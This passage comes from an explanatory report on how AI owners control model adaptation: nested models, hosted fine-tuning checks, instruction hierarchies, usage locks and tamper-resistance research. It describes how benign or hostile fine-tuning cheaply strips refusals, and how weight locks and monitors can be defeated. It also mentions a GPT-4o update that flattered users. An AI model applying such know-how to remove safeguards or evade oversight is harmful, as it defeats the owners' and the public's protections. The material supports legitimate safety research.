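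*Nemotron Elastic* (2025) put models with 9 and 6 billion weights inside one with 12 billion. Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Star Elastic*, did the same with a larger reasoning model from the chip company NVIDIA, which has 30 billion weights and uses about 3.6 billion of them for each token. Their method has three main steps:

1. They measure how much each part of the model contributes to its output and rank the parts by importance.
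2. A small added network, the router, learns which parts to keep for each target size. A smaller model always uses the most important parts of the larger one.
3. They train all the sizes together to imitate the original model, switching between sizes as training proceeds.

Step 3 needs some care because the sizes compete for the same weights. When every size got an equal share of training on long texts, the full model got worse, so Taghibakhshi and colleagues gave it half the training and split the rest between the two smaller ones. The finished model contains versions with 30, 23 and 12 billion weights:

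| Measure | 30 billion | 23 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025), % | 88.5 | 85.6 | 78.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA), % | 72.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench v5), % | 72.7 | 67.3 | 55.2 |
| Relative output per chip | 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| Memory if loaded alone, gigabytes | 58.9 | 44.0 | 23.2 |

Storing all three versions takes 58.9 gigabytes because the largest contains the two smaller ones. Taghibakhshi and colleagues estimate that separate models would take 126.1 gigabytes. The largest version performed about as well as the original model, so the owner could create the smaller ones without weakening its premium product.

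A free tier on the smallest version would score 10 points lower in mathematics and 15 points lower in science, but each chip would produce 2.4 times as much output. Utility modulation could reduce accuracy by a similar amount but would save no computing. Two sizes can also be combined. When the 23-billion-parameter version did the reasoning and the 30-billion-parameter version wrote the answer, accuracy was up to 16% higher and responses were up to 1.9 times as fast as with NVIDIA's usual way of limiting reasoning.

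Unlike AIM, nested models need training. This one took 160 billion tokens, which Taghibakhshi and colleagues say is about a seventh of what compressing each size separately would need, but that is still far more training than most users could afford. It offers three quality levels, while adding noise allows a continuous range. After changing the shared weights, the owner has to test three versions, which is much less work than testing a hundred variants. Neither method teaches the model anything about a particular customer's work.

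Nested models give the owner a form of control that adding noise does not. The owner can extract the 12-billion-parameter version without further training and release it alone. Someone who downloads it can fine-tune it like any other open-weight model, but cannot restore the full version by deleting a line of code, because the other 18 billion weights are still on the owner's servers.

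## Adaptation inside the owner's service

An owner that keeps its model's weights on its own servers can still let customers change them there. It can read a customer's training examples before using them, test the new variant before releasing it, watch how people use it, and switch it off if something goes wrong. An owner that has published its weights has none of these controls over copies on other people's machines.

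Customers give up some independence in return. The law firm would upload its past reviews, wait for the owner's tests, and then rely on a variant that it cannot copy or keep. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well the checks work and how the owner uses its power over the customer.

### Checks before and after training

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process in the service that the company is now winding down:

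1. The customer uploads at least 10 example prompts with the answers it wants. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones.
2. OpenAI trains the model on them. It saves a checkpoint after each pass through the data and keeps the last three.
3. It tests the finished variant in 13 safety categories, which include threats, hate, self-harm, violence, sexual content, sensitive data and advice on committing crimes.
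4. It compares the failures in each category with a pass mark, and blocks the variant from deployment if too many answers fail.
5. It tells the customer which categories failed, so that the customer can change the data and try again.

Microsoft's service for fine-tuning OpenAI's models adds a scan of the training examples for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm before training starts. The job fails if the scan finds any of these above a set severity. The customer learns which categories caused the failure and pays nothing for the failed job. After training, Microsoft tests the model before the customer can deploy it. Because the scan checks what the examples contain rather than what they are for, a law firm that trained a model on its criminal cases could have trouble with the violence category even if its purpose was legitimate.

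A pass mark also produces mistakes by chance, because the owner can try only a sample of prompts. Suppose an owner tries 100 prompts in a category and blocks any variant that answers more than 5 of them harmfully. A variant with a true harmful-answer rate of 4% is within the limit, but the owner would block it about 21% of the time. A variant with a true rate of 7% would pass about 29% of the time. With 1,000 prompts and the same 5% limit, the first error rate falls to about 5% and the second to less than 1%. The owner can automate the test, so using a larger sample takes fairly little extra work.

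Customers have little recourse when a check goes wrong. *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, describes a customer who trained GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans. An earlier variant had passed OpenAI's tests, but a new one trained on the same dataset with the same settings failed. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out a fix and that the customer might need to wait a day or two before retrying.

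OpenAI's 13 screening categories all concern what a model writes. They do not cover an AI agent's actions, such as deleting the wrong files, or the quality of a contract review, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations too. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) shows that screening also misses some harmful fine-tunes, so an owner has reason to keep moderating a fine-tuned model after release.

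### How harmless training can weaken safeguards

Screening out harmful training data is not enough to keep a model safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites five studies in which ordinary, harmless training data damaged a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, warned in a policy brief that customer fine-tuning is "fundamentally at odds" with the safeguards in the original model.

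It also summarises several explanations, one of which is that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Suppose a model has two likely openings after a harmful request: a word that begins a refusal, with a logit of 4, and a word that begins a helpful answer, with a logit of 1. The model refuses about 95% of the time. The law firm's examples are all innocent contract reviews, and each begins directly with the answer. If training on them lowers the refusal's logit by 2 and raises the helpful answer's by 2, the model will refuse the harmful request only about 27% of the time.

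Another explanation is that safety depends on a small share of the weights, which ordinary training can disturb. A model may also drift back towards what it learned in its initial training, because that used far more data than the safety training.

The loss of safety varies a great deal. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) measured it in three models that take audio as input. The researchers fine-tuned the models on harmless audio from four datasets, then tried to get harmful answers using two safety benchmarks. The success rate rose from single digits to as much as 87.12%. The highest rate came from audio that the researchers had selected for its closeness to harmful material. Fine-tuning on a law firm's contracts would probably do less damage. Snowdon, the Thomson Reuters version of Qwen, lost less than a point on refusals after much more deliberate retraining.

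Testing the finished variant therefore matters more than scanning the data, since the firm's reviews contain nothing a scan should flag. The owner can also act during training, for example by mixing safety examples into the customer's data. This is replay again, used to preserve refusals instead of skill in coding or French.

Fine-tuning may weaken a model's refusals without removing its internal signals of harm. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a simple test of these signals could still identify harmfulness after refusals had weakened. An owner that runs the fine-tuned model could use such a test to block harmful requests, but a user with a downloaded copy could leave the test out.

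The evidence suggests that hosted fine-tuning is safer than releasing open weights, but only if the owner tests every variant. An owner that sold fine-tuning without those tests would be distributing models with weakened safeguards under its own name.

### Adapting a model by instruction

Customers can also adapt a hosted model with written instructions, which do not change its weights. Owners publish rules limiting what these instructions can do.

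OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, whose late-2025 versions rank instructions by authority. Root rules hold whatever anyone asks. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. Instructions from the developer, meaning the business that builds a product on the model, rank third, followed by those from the product's users. Default guidelines, such as those on tone, rank last, and developers and users can both override them.

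Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a business customer, or "operator", can confine Claude to certain tasks, give it another name and personality, and loosen or tighten many of its defaults. An operator cannot turn Claude against the people using it, or have it deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A short list of hard constraints applies to everyone. The US appeals court ruling *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) gives tasks involving biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons as examples of those Anthropic has disabled.

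Either company's rules allow most of what the law firm wants. The firm could tell the model to flag uncapped indemnities first, propose the standard clause and use the word "must". A firm that defends chemical manufacturers might have some technical questions blocked, whatever its instructions. Both companies train their models to follow these rules, but a model can still refuse a request the rules allow or answer one they prohibit.

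Adaptation through instructions suits the owner well because every customer uses the same weights. The owner can repair a safeguard once and has no variants to test. A customer can move its instructions to a new model by copying the text, although it should check the results again.

However, the model has to process the instructions with every request. If the firm's style guide and sample reviews take 20,000 tokens and a contract takes 10,000, each request is three times as long as it would be with a variant already trained on the style. Discounts for repeated text reduce the added cost but do not remove it. Instructions also work best when the firm can put its preferences into words, and much of a partner's judgement may be easier to show in 3,000 examples than to write down.

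### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI has decided that instructions are enough for most customers. In 2025 it was still telling businesses that fine-tuning was like having a suit tailored. It closed fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026 and to inactive customers on July 2, and will close it to everyone else on January 6, 2027. A firm that fine-tuned a model in March 2026 and then left it unused until autumn could not have updated it.

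OpenAI gave developers its reason for ending self-serve fine-tuning in an email, but didn't include it in the published schedule. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.5 and other recent models are "much better at following instructions and formats" than older ones. OpenAI added that prompting was now cheaper and faster, so fewer uses required fine-tuning.

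This reason is plausible. Most of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey of deployed agents did not tune their models' weights, and some said that existing models did what they needed. Sawers also quotes Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant, who says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Sawers was writing for the blog of Tessl, which sells some of those alternatives and so has a commercial interest in this view.

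OpenAI's comparison is also incomplete. According to a customer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, the only models open to fine-tuning were the GPT-4.1 family, for training on examples, and o4-mini, for reinforcement learning. Customers could therefore compare a tuned GPT-4.1 with a prompted GPT-5.5, but not with a tuned GPT-5.5. Even if the prompted GPT-5.5 performed better, tuning might have improved it further.

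Customers offered other explanations. In *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money and complained that the change weakened the main appeal of its services. A customer in the other thread guessed that OpenAI was short of chips and objected that new models had come with large price increases. These are guesses, but a company that needed its chips for other products would have good reason to stop running lightly used variants.

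OpenAI was closing other tools for adaptation at the same time. In June it announced that on November 30 it would shut down its Evals platform, which customers used to test their models, and stop hosting their reusable prompts. It advised customers to move the prompts into their own software, which meant extra work but also meant that OpenAI could no longer withdraw them.

The withdrawal may also reduce OpenAI's control by sending customers to other developers' models, whose variants OpenAI cannot test or recall. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, wrote that companies such as Cursor and Cognition were training models more than ever, while everyone else had moved to prompts and surrounding software. Companies that still want to train can use Google's service for Gemini or Amazon's for Claude, according to Sawers. They can also use open-weight models, including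 most of those on Tinker.

### The case against depending on the owner

Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues at the University of Waterloo argue in *Project Greenhouse* (2026) that organisations should avoid this dependence altogether. They define one part of sovereignty as the ability to build, run and maintain AI without an outside provider's continued cooperation. A customer without this ability is exposed to changes in price, terms of service and permitted uses, and can lose access entirely.

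A customer can lose access even when the owner doesn't want to cut it off. On June 12, 2026, a US government directive restricted foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both for all its customers, including American firms. The government later lifted the restrictions, but a law firm in the middle of a large transaction could hardly have waited.

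An owner can also reduce what a customer gets without withdrawing anything. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it used a less capable model to answer requests that its safeguards flagged, including some on biology and cybersecurity. There may have been good safety reasons for this, but Lin and colleagues argue that the customer had little say in it.

Organisations also worry about confidentiality. The software company Palantir advises them to insist on zero data retention, under which a provider keeps no prompts, outputs or usage data after answering a request. Lin and colleagues report that Palantir also warns that information might still leak by other routes, and that such an agreement does not guarantee access. Zero retention would also limit the owner's ability to monitor use, because the owner could screen each request as it arrives but could not later search past requests for patterns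 of misuse.

A firm can download an open-weight model, which no owner can switch off, but Lin and colleagues think this solves only part of the problem. Developers of these models often do not disclose their training data, so a firm can't tell whether a model learned from material it had no right to use, or whether someone planted a hidden behaviour in it. Retraining can correct the faults that a firm tests for, but it may miss others. The developer might also stop publishing new versions, or publish them on stricter terms, which would leave a firm that had built everything on that series without a usable upgrade.

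Their own standard is much stricter. A model is "fully open and sovereign" only if anyone could rebuild its weights from public data with public code. They trained a reranker that meets this standard, running most of the experiments on no more than a handful of chips. A reranker sorts search results by relevance, and theirs performs competitively with rerankers built on open-weight models.

A law firm could use a reranker to find the right precedents, but it would need another model to review contracts. Lin and colleagues accept that their models cannot compete with those of the leading companies on general reasoning or coding, and expect early systems to combine their models with a proprietary one that coordinates the work. Their argument about the risks of dependence is strong, but full sovereignty is currently available only for fairly narrow tasks, and most organisations will have to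 depend on an outside provider for the rest.

Many customers are accepting the partial remedy of open-weight models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that these models' share of the tokens passing through a gateway run by Vercel rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. Gateway customers probably switch models more readily than others, so the shift elsewhere may be smaller. Gillin emphasises cost and choice, and it is unclear how many customers moved because they feared losing access.

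### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US government, which has much more power than an ordinary customer, has made a similar complaint about dependence. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Claude under a contract that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Anthropic refused to relax those terms. On February 27, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly directed the Department to label the company a supply-chain risk.

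Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of court cases, reports that the Department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems, and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic said it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. It also pointed out that the Department wanted it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which is hard to reconcile with treating the company as a security risk.

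Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August on all but one of its claims. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

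In the other case, the appeals court in Washington ruled the opposite way on September 25, upholding the label by two votes to one. The law in that case defines supply-chain risk as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that these words describe hostile states and other bad actors, so they could not apply to an American company enforcing its published terms.

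The majority read "manipulate" as simply to operate or control skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to allow. On that reading, the owner's motives are irrelevant, and what counts is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article by CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, quotes this passage.

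The D.C. Circuit majority accepted, in effect, that an owner's influence over its model can itself be a security risk. It pointed to Anthropic's admission that the company builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had stopped the model more than once from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Department had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way, which left the Department unsure whether the model would perform when needed.

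Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". In her view, the majority's definition would make any supplier a risk if it was willing and able to enforce limits that the Department considered unreasonable. Every major owner builds some limits into its models, so the definition could apply to many owners besides Anthropic.

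The government does have a serious argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) writes for the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Department. He objects that it creates uncertainty when a supplier of something essential keeps control over lawful military uses. It would be dangerous for a commander to discover in the middle of an operation that the model will refuse an order.

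But the Department could have ended its own dependence by buying from someone else. The label also keeps Claude out of contractors' work for the Department. That restriction is easier to justify if Anthropic could secretly disable a system than if it openly declines certain jobs.

An owner's control also depends on how it delivers the model. In April, the D.C. Circuit asked the parties whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. An owner that hosts a model can change it at any time. It would lose that ability if it handed over a sealed copy, but the copy would still contain any restrictions the owner had trained into it. To remove those restrictions, the customer would need both the weights and permission to retrain the model.

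On October 13, Anthropic asked all the court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves US companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

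## Locks built into released weights

Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the owner can no longer monitor, update or withdraw that copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company restored an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. But releasing weights gives users privacy and independence, and lets them adapt a model to languages and fields that large companies neglect. It also lets researchers audit the model and repeat each other's experiments.

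Usage locks are meant to let owners release a model's weights while keeping some control over how the model is used. Some make the model useless without a secret key. Others leave the public model working but hide certain abilities, and still others let anyone run the model but make it harder to fine-tune. If such locks worked, a law firm could run the model on its own servers to review contracts, and the owner would still have some control over who else could use or change it.

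### Locking the whole model

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, describe a lock called ADALOC. They designed it for models that an owner licenses to customers, in case a copy leaks. The owner applies it in three steps:

1. In each layer, it adds up the absolute values of the weights belonging to each neuron, one of the units that make up the layer, and selects the 5% of neurons with the highest totals.
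2. It copies the positions and values of those weights into a file, which is the key, and sets them to zero in the model.
3. An authorised machine writes the values back and has the full model again.

Removing so few weights is enough to lock the model because the largest ones carry much of the signal. Without the key, accuracy fell to about the level of random guessing, from 81.4% to 1.2% for an image classifier with 100 classes and from 87.2% to 25.3% for a text classifier with four.

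These measurements are better evidence than the accompanying theorem. Wang, Ma and colleagues calculate that locking 5% of the weights in each of $L$ layers multiplies the variance of the output by at most $0.95^L$. In a 12-layer network, up to 54% of the variance could remain. And if every logit shrinks by the same factor, the highest stays the highest, so the answer doesn't change.

ADALOC's main advance is a lock that survives updates. When an owner fine-tunes all the weights of a locked model, the network can learn the new task without the weights held back as the key, and the updated model then works for everybody. ADALOC trains only the weights in the key and freezes the rest, so the locked part stays the same and is still useless alone. The key's weights keep their positions, so the owner only has to send authorised users the new values. For a model with 8 billion weights, that would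 be roughly 0.8 gigabytes instead of 16 for the full model.

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, locked it, and then updated it to recognise 100 kinds of object. The updated model was 88.88% accurate with the key and 1.02% without it. With three earlier locks, the updated model was still 76 to 87% accurate without the key.

A customer with the key can adapt the model, but only by training that 5%. In the image tests, this usually worked about as well as full fine-tuning. It was worse at judging the sentiment of tweets, where one language model scored 66.2%, compared with 74.5% under full fine-tuning, and another scored 67.5%, compared with 73.5%. On a yes-or-no test of whether a passage answers a question, both methods scored only 61 to 63%, so close to guessing that the comparison is not very informative. Contract review is harder than any of these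 tasks, and nobody knows whether training 5% of the weights would be enough for it.

The lock is also less secure than it first appears. The paper cites an estimate that a supercomputer might need millions of years to crack a multi-layer network, but a thief doesn't need the original weights, only ones that work. In a test where the thief had up to 20% of the task's training data, retraining raised accuracy to 6.1% on the 100-class task and 26.6% on a 10-class one, which is still nearly useless. But the earlier locks failed because training on a whole dataset produced a working model despite the gap, and a thief with that much data might well defeat ADALOC the same way.

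A paying customer could still copy the model, because the key makes it complete. Wang, Ma and colleagues rely on secure enclaves to prevent this. These are protected areas of a chip that even the machine's operator cannot read, and they assume that nobody breaks into one. The law firm would therefore need suitable hardware as well as a key. Without that hardware, ADALOC protects the owner against outsiders but not against the firm.

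### Asking permission for every request

In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) set the more ambitious goal of letting users run a model locally while requiring the owner's permission for each request. OML stands for "open-access, monetizable and loyal", where "loyal" means that the model gives good answers only when its owner has authorised them.

Let $M$ be the original model, $M'$ the locked one, $x$ a request and $p_x$ the permission that the owner issues for it. If $d$ measures how much two answers differ, the lock must satisfy

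$$d\big(M'(x,p_x),\,M(x)\big) \le \epsilon_{\text{utility}} \quad\text{and}\quad d\big(M'(x,p),\,M(x)\big) > \epsilon_{\text{robust}}$$

for every invalid permission $p$, with $\epsilon_{\text{robust}}$ larger than $\epsilon_{\text{utility}}$. In words, an authorised answer must be almost as good as the original model's and an unauthorised one must be clearly worse. The locked model must also run nearly as fast as the original. And it must be too hard for anyone to forge a permission or to extract a copy that works without one.

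A simple check at the start of the program would meet the two conditions but fail on security, because the user could delete it, just as a user with the weights could delete the noise that AIM adds to its logits. The check has to be so entangled with the rest of the calculation that removing it ruins the model. Cheng and colleagues consider five ways to get at least part of the way there:

| Construction | How it enforces permission | Main weakness |
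|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Scrambles the program so that the check is hard to find | No proof that a skilled engineer could not find it |
| Secure hardware | Decrypts and runs the model only inside an enclave | Users need the right chips and must trust their maker |
| Homomorphic encryption | Computes on encrypted data, and only the owner can decrypt the answer | Often 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
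| Hybrid | Puts a small essential part in an enclave or encrypts it, and scrambles the rest | Inherits the weaknesses of each part |
| OML 1.0 | Uses fingerprints that show a model's origin to catch unlicensed services | Acts only after the misuse |

The paper *OML* builds and tests only OML 1.0, which does not require users to get permission in advance. Cheng (2025), in slides also titled *OML*, describes it as a version "without Loyalty". He acknowledges that purely private use would go unnoticed and that an owner cannot revoke access after giving someone the model.

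Of the other constructions, secure hardware is closer to practical use than homomorphic encryption. Homomorphic encryption would slow a one-minute contract review to between 17 hours and 69 days, and Casper and colleagues add that current encryption software can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Cheng and colleagues ruled out secure hardware for large models because they knew of no commercial AI chips with enclaves, but Wang, Ma and colleagues report that Google now runs Gemini models inside enclaves on its own AI chips. Those chips are in Google's data centres, though, and Casper and colleagues expect locks tied to particular hardware to be useful for safety only in niche applications.

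Any such lock also has mathematical limits. Someone who wants to copy the model can train on every authorised answer. Cheng and colleagues prove that perfect protection is impossible against an adversary with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers. They show that the number of answers needed for a good copy grows with the complexity of the model and with $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the copier will accept, so halving the error takes about four times as many answers. An owner would have to cap each customer's requests below that number, but the formula contains unknown constants, so the owner can't use it to calculate the cap.

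The scheme's promises of privacy and safety conflict. To get permission, the firm would send the owner a coded form of its request, which could keep the contract itself secret. The owner could count and charge for requests but could not judge whether any were harmful. If the coded request revealed enough for the owner to judge that, the firm would lose some confidentiality.

OML has one clear advantage for a firm that wants to adapt its model. The owner cannot alter a copy after delivering it, so the model would keep behaving the same way. But a scrambled or encrypted model is hard to fine-tune. Cheng includes fine-tuning in his definition of openness, yet he lists lost flexibility among the general weaknesses of constructions that check permission in advance. He concludes that these weaknesses make them impractical.

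### Hiding some abilities behind a key

El Feghali and colleagues designed a lock for models that anyone may download. Their Tiered Language Models work normally without a key, and the key unlocks further abilities stored in the same weights.

In a Tiered Language Model, the key is a list of swaps involving about 5% of the weights. The swaps exchange neurons between layers, and also attention heads, the parts of a layer that let one token draw on others. Swapping weights can change what a network computes even though it still contains the same numbers. For example, suppose the first layer of a tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and adds 1, and the second layer multiplies the result by 5. An input of 1 gives 15, but if the 2 and the 5 trade places, the same input gives 12.

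Swapping parts of an ordinary model would only break it, so the owner has to train both arrangements from the start. This takes two stages:

1. The owner trains the public and the keyed arrangement together on public text. The swappable weights learn only from the keyed arrangement's mistakes, while the remaining 95% learn from both. Because the public arrangement has no influence over the swappable weights, it learns to rely on the others.
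2. The owner freezes the 95% and trains the swappable weights on private data in the keyed arrangement. These weights are still present in the public model, so the loss includes a penalty for disturbing it:

$$L = L_{\text{private}} + \beta\, D_{\text{public}}$$

Here $L_{\text{private}}$ is the keyed arrangement's loss on the private data, and $D_{\text{public}}$ measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have moved since the end of the first stage. $\beta$ is 0.1 in the experiments.

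In one experiment, El Feghali and colleagues trained a model with 180 million weights on the biographies of 400 invented people, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. The model recalled the facts about all 400 exactly with the key and none without it. A model with 650 million weights learned Spanish in its keyed arrangement, while the public arrangement got no better at Spanish and no worse at English. The larger model also learned to follow instructions only when it had the key. The researchers then gave a 180-million-weight model three keys, for German, Turkish and Spanish, with each higher level of access including the ones below it.

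The method adds roughly 11% to the cost of training, or $11 million on a run that would otherwise cost $100 million. The keyed arrangement needs training only once every 20 steps, which adds about 5% to the computation. The public model also needed about 6% more steps to become as good as an ordinary one.

However, an owner cannot add this lock to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues swapped even a small share of the weights in Qwen3-8B, its abilities collapsed. Thomson Reuters built Thomson from a model that Alibaba had already trained, so it could not have used this lock. Only organisations that train models from scratch can use the method, and they must choose it before training begins.

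El Feghali and colleagues also used the biographies to test the lock. Fine-tuning the public model on half of them revealed nothing about the other half. An attacker who knew part of the key recovered almost nothing until that part exceeded 90%. These results are encouraging, but the team stresses that it tried only three kinds of attack, on small models, and offers no cryptographic proof. Private training also leaves traces in the weights that partly reveal which ones the key moves, though not how it moves them.

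Random facts may also be unusually easy to protect. Nobody can work out an invented salary from other people's salaries, so an outsider can get it only from the weights. An outsider who wants a Spanish-speaking model, however, can train the public one on Spanish text. The lock would then stop others from copying the owner's work, but not from gaining the ability. This matters a lot to an owner worried about dangerous skills, because a determined user may be able to teach the public model much of what the key hides.

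The key for a model with 100 billion weights would take up about 266 kilobytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for a LoRA adapter of similar effect. A key this small could be emailed to a firm, but one careless employee could also post it online. If every customer has the same key, a single leak unlocks every copy ever downloaded, and the owner cannot change the lock on those copies.

Of the locks in this section, this one interferes least with ordinary adaptation. In the biography tests, the locked public model learned new facts about as quickly as a model with no lock. But a firm that had paid for the key would have to check that fine-tuning the model on its house style had not damaged the private abilities, because full fine-tuning changes weights that both arrangements share.

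### Making fine-tuning less useful

An owner might let anyone run its model but want to decide who changes it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose a method for this, called Private Mask Pre-Training, in *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models*. Early in training, the owner finds the 70% of weights with the largest gradients, meaning those that would affect the loss most if they changed. Once this selection is stable, the owner trains only those weights and leaves the other 30% at their random starting values. The owner then publishes all the weights but keeps secret the mask, which is the list of trained weights.

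The released model works because its trained weights have adjusted to the random weights around them. A user who fine-tunes it without the mask changes both kinds, and changing the random weights disrupts that adjustment and undoes part of the gain from fine-tuning. A customer with the mask can avoid this by keeping the random weights fixed.

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the method on GLUE, a set of language tests, with a small model of GPT-2's design and one of TinyLlama's, which has 1.1 billion weights. Averaging the nine scores they give for each case produces these percentages:

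| Model | Training | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary | 42.1 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-2 | Private mask | 42.0 | 47.0 | 44.2 |
| TinyLlama | Ordinary | 38.4 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| TinyLlama | Private mask | 42.2 | 58.8 | 59.6 |

For TinyLlama, the mask cut the gain from full fine-tuning from about 30 points to 17, and the gain from LoRA from 28 to under 17. The model still kept more than half of its improvement, so "non-fine-tunable" is too strong a name for it. The effect was proportionally larger for GPT-2, where the gain from full fine-tuning fell from 9 points to 2. Changing the learning rate or training for longer did not restore the lost performance.

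It is less clear that the released model is as good as an ordinary one. Wang, Li and colleagues conclude that it is, because the scores before fine-tuning are similar, but those scores are mostly close to chance. All four models were about 50% accurate at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference. The masked models might be harder to fine-tune simply because they learned less. However, the model was easier to fine-tune when the researchers chose the 70% of weights at random, which counts against this explanation because it shows that the choice of weights matters.

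The models had also barely been trained. Training ran for 20,000 steps, each using 32 blocks of 256 tokens, for a total of about 164 million tokens. That is 0.15 tokens for each of TinyLlama's weights, whereas El Feghali and colleagues used about 100 per weight. These experiments therefore don't show how the method would affect a fully trained model.

The method treats all fine-tuning alike, which is a problem for both safety and business. A firm that wants its reviews to match its partners' judgement needs most of the gain from fine-tuning, but someone who wants to remove a safeguard may need only a crude change. The experiments did not test whether the mask prevents such a change. Even for customers with the mask, authorised fine-tuning made up for only part of the damage.

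Such a customer would also lose some of the efficiency of sharing a base model. An ordinary LoRA correction $BA$ changes every weight in a matrix, including the random ones. The customer would have to set the correction to zero at those weights, and the server could then no longer use the shortcut $B(Ax)$, which lets it run many adapters on one model with little extra computation.

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) examines another approach, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes further training slow. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 3, an owner could replace the 3 with two weights, 100 and 0.03. The product is the same, but a small change to the second weight now has 100 times the effect, so a training step of the usual size overshoots. The user has to take many more, much smaller steps. The paper considers only methods that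 slow training on any data, so this approach too would hinder the law firm as much as someone with harmful aims.

### How released models stand up to tampering

None of these locks has a long record of outside testing, but several years of research on making safeguards survive fine-tuning offer a reasonable guide. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering, from customisation that weakens safeguards by accident to deliberate attempts to remove them. For each model and each kind of tampering, it tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. It counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model too damaged to be useful would be less of a threat.

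Researchers scored harmful answers from 0 to 1 according to how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, including five versions of Llama 3 8B to which other researchers had added defences. The tests measured whether models still refuse harmful requests, and did not include ADALOC, Tiered Language Models or Private Mask Pre-Training. Those three could do better, but the developers of the five defences had also reported good results in their own tests.

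Casper and colleagues also found that developers across the field often report that their tamper-resistant models' safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. When other teams test such safeguards, the best survive only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The review concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can realistically aim only to make this difficult.

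It is doubtful that current methods make removing safeguards difficult enough to deter people. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model for less than $200. Suitable training data may be harder to get than computing power, but according to the review, it is unclear how much of an obstacle that is. People have already published thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

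Casper and colleagues see more promise in leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because users cannot unlock knowledge that a model never acquired. In one study, filtering out material related to biological threats took less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and the resulting model withstood thousands of steps of fine-tuning. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for behaviour such as rudeness or refusing harmful requests. A filtered model can also still answer questions about a dangerous subject if someone gives it a textbook.

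This approach suits an owner that wants nobody to have a dangerous ability, but not one that wants to sell the ability to selected customers. That owner could publish a limited model and keep the full one on its own servers, as the makers of nested models can, so that outsiders have no locked weights to attack. El Feghali and colleagues object that this excludes organisations that cannot send their data to anyone, and prevents researchers from studying the withheld weights. The objection is fair, but until locks have survived serious outside testing, an owner should not release an ability that it could not accept outsiders unlocking.

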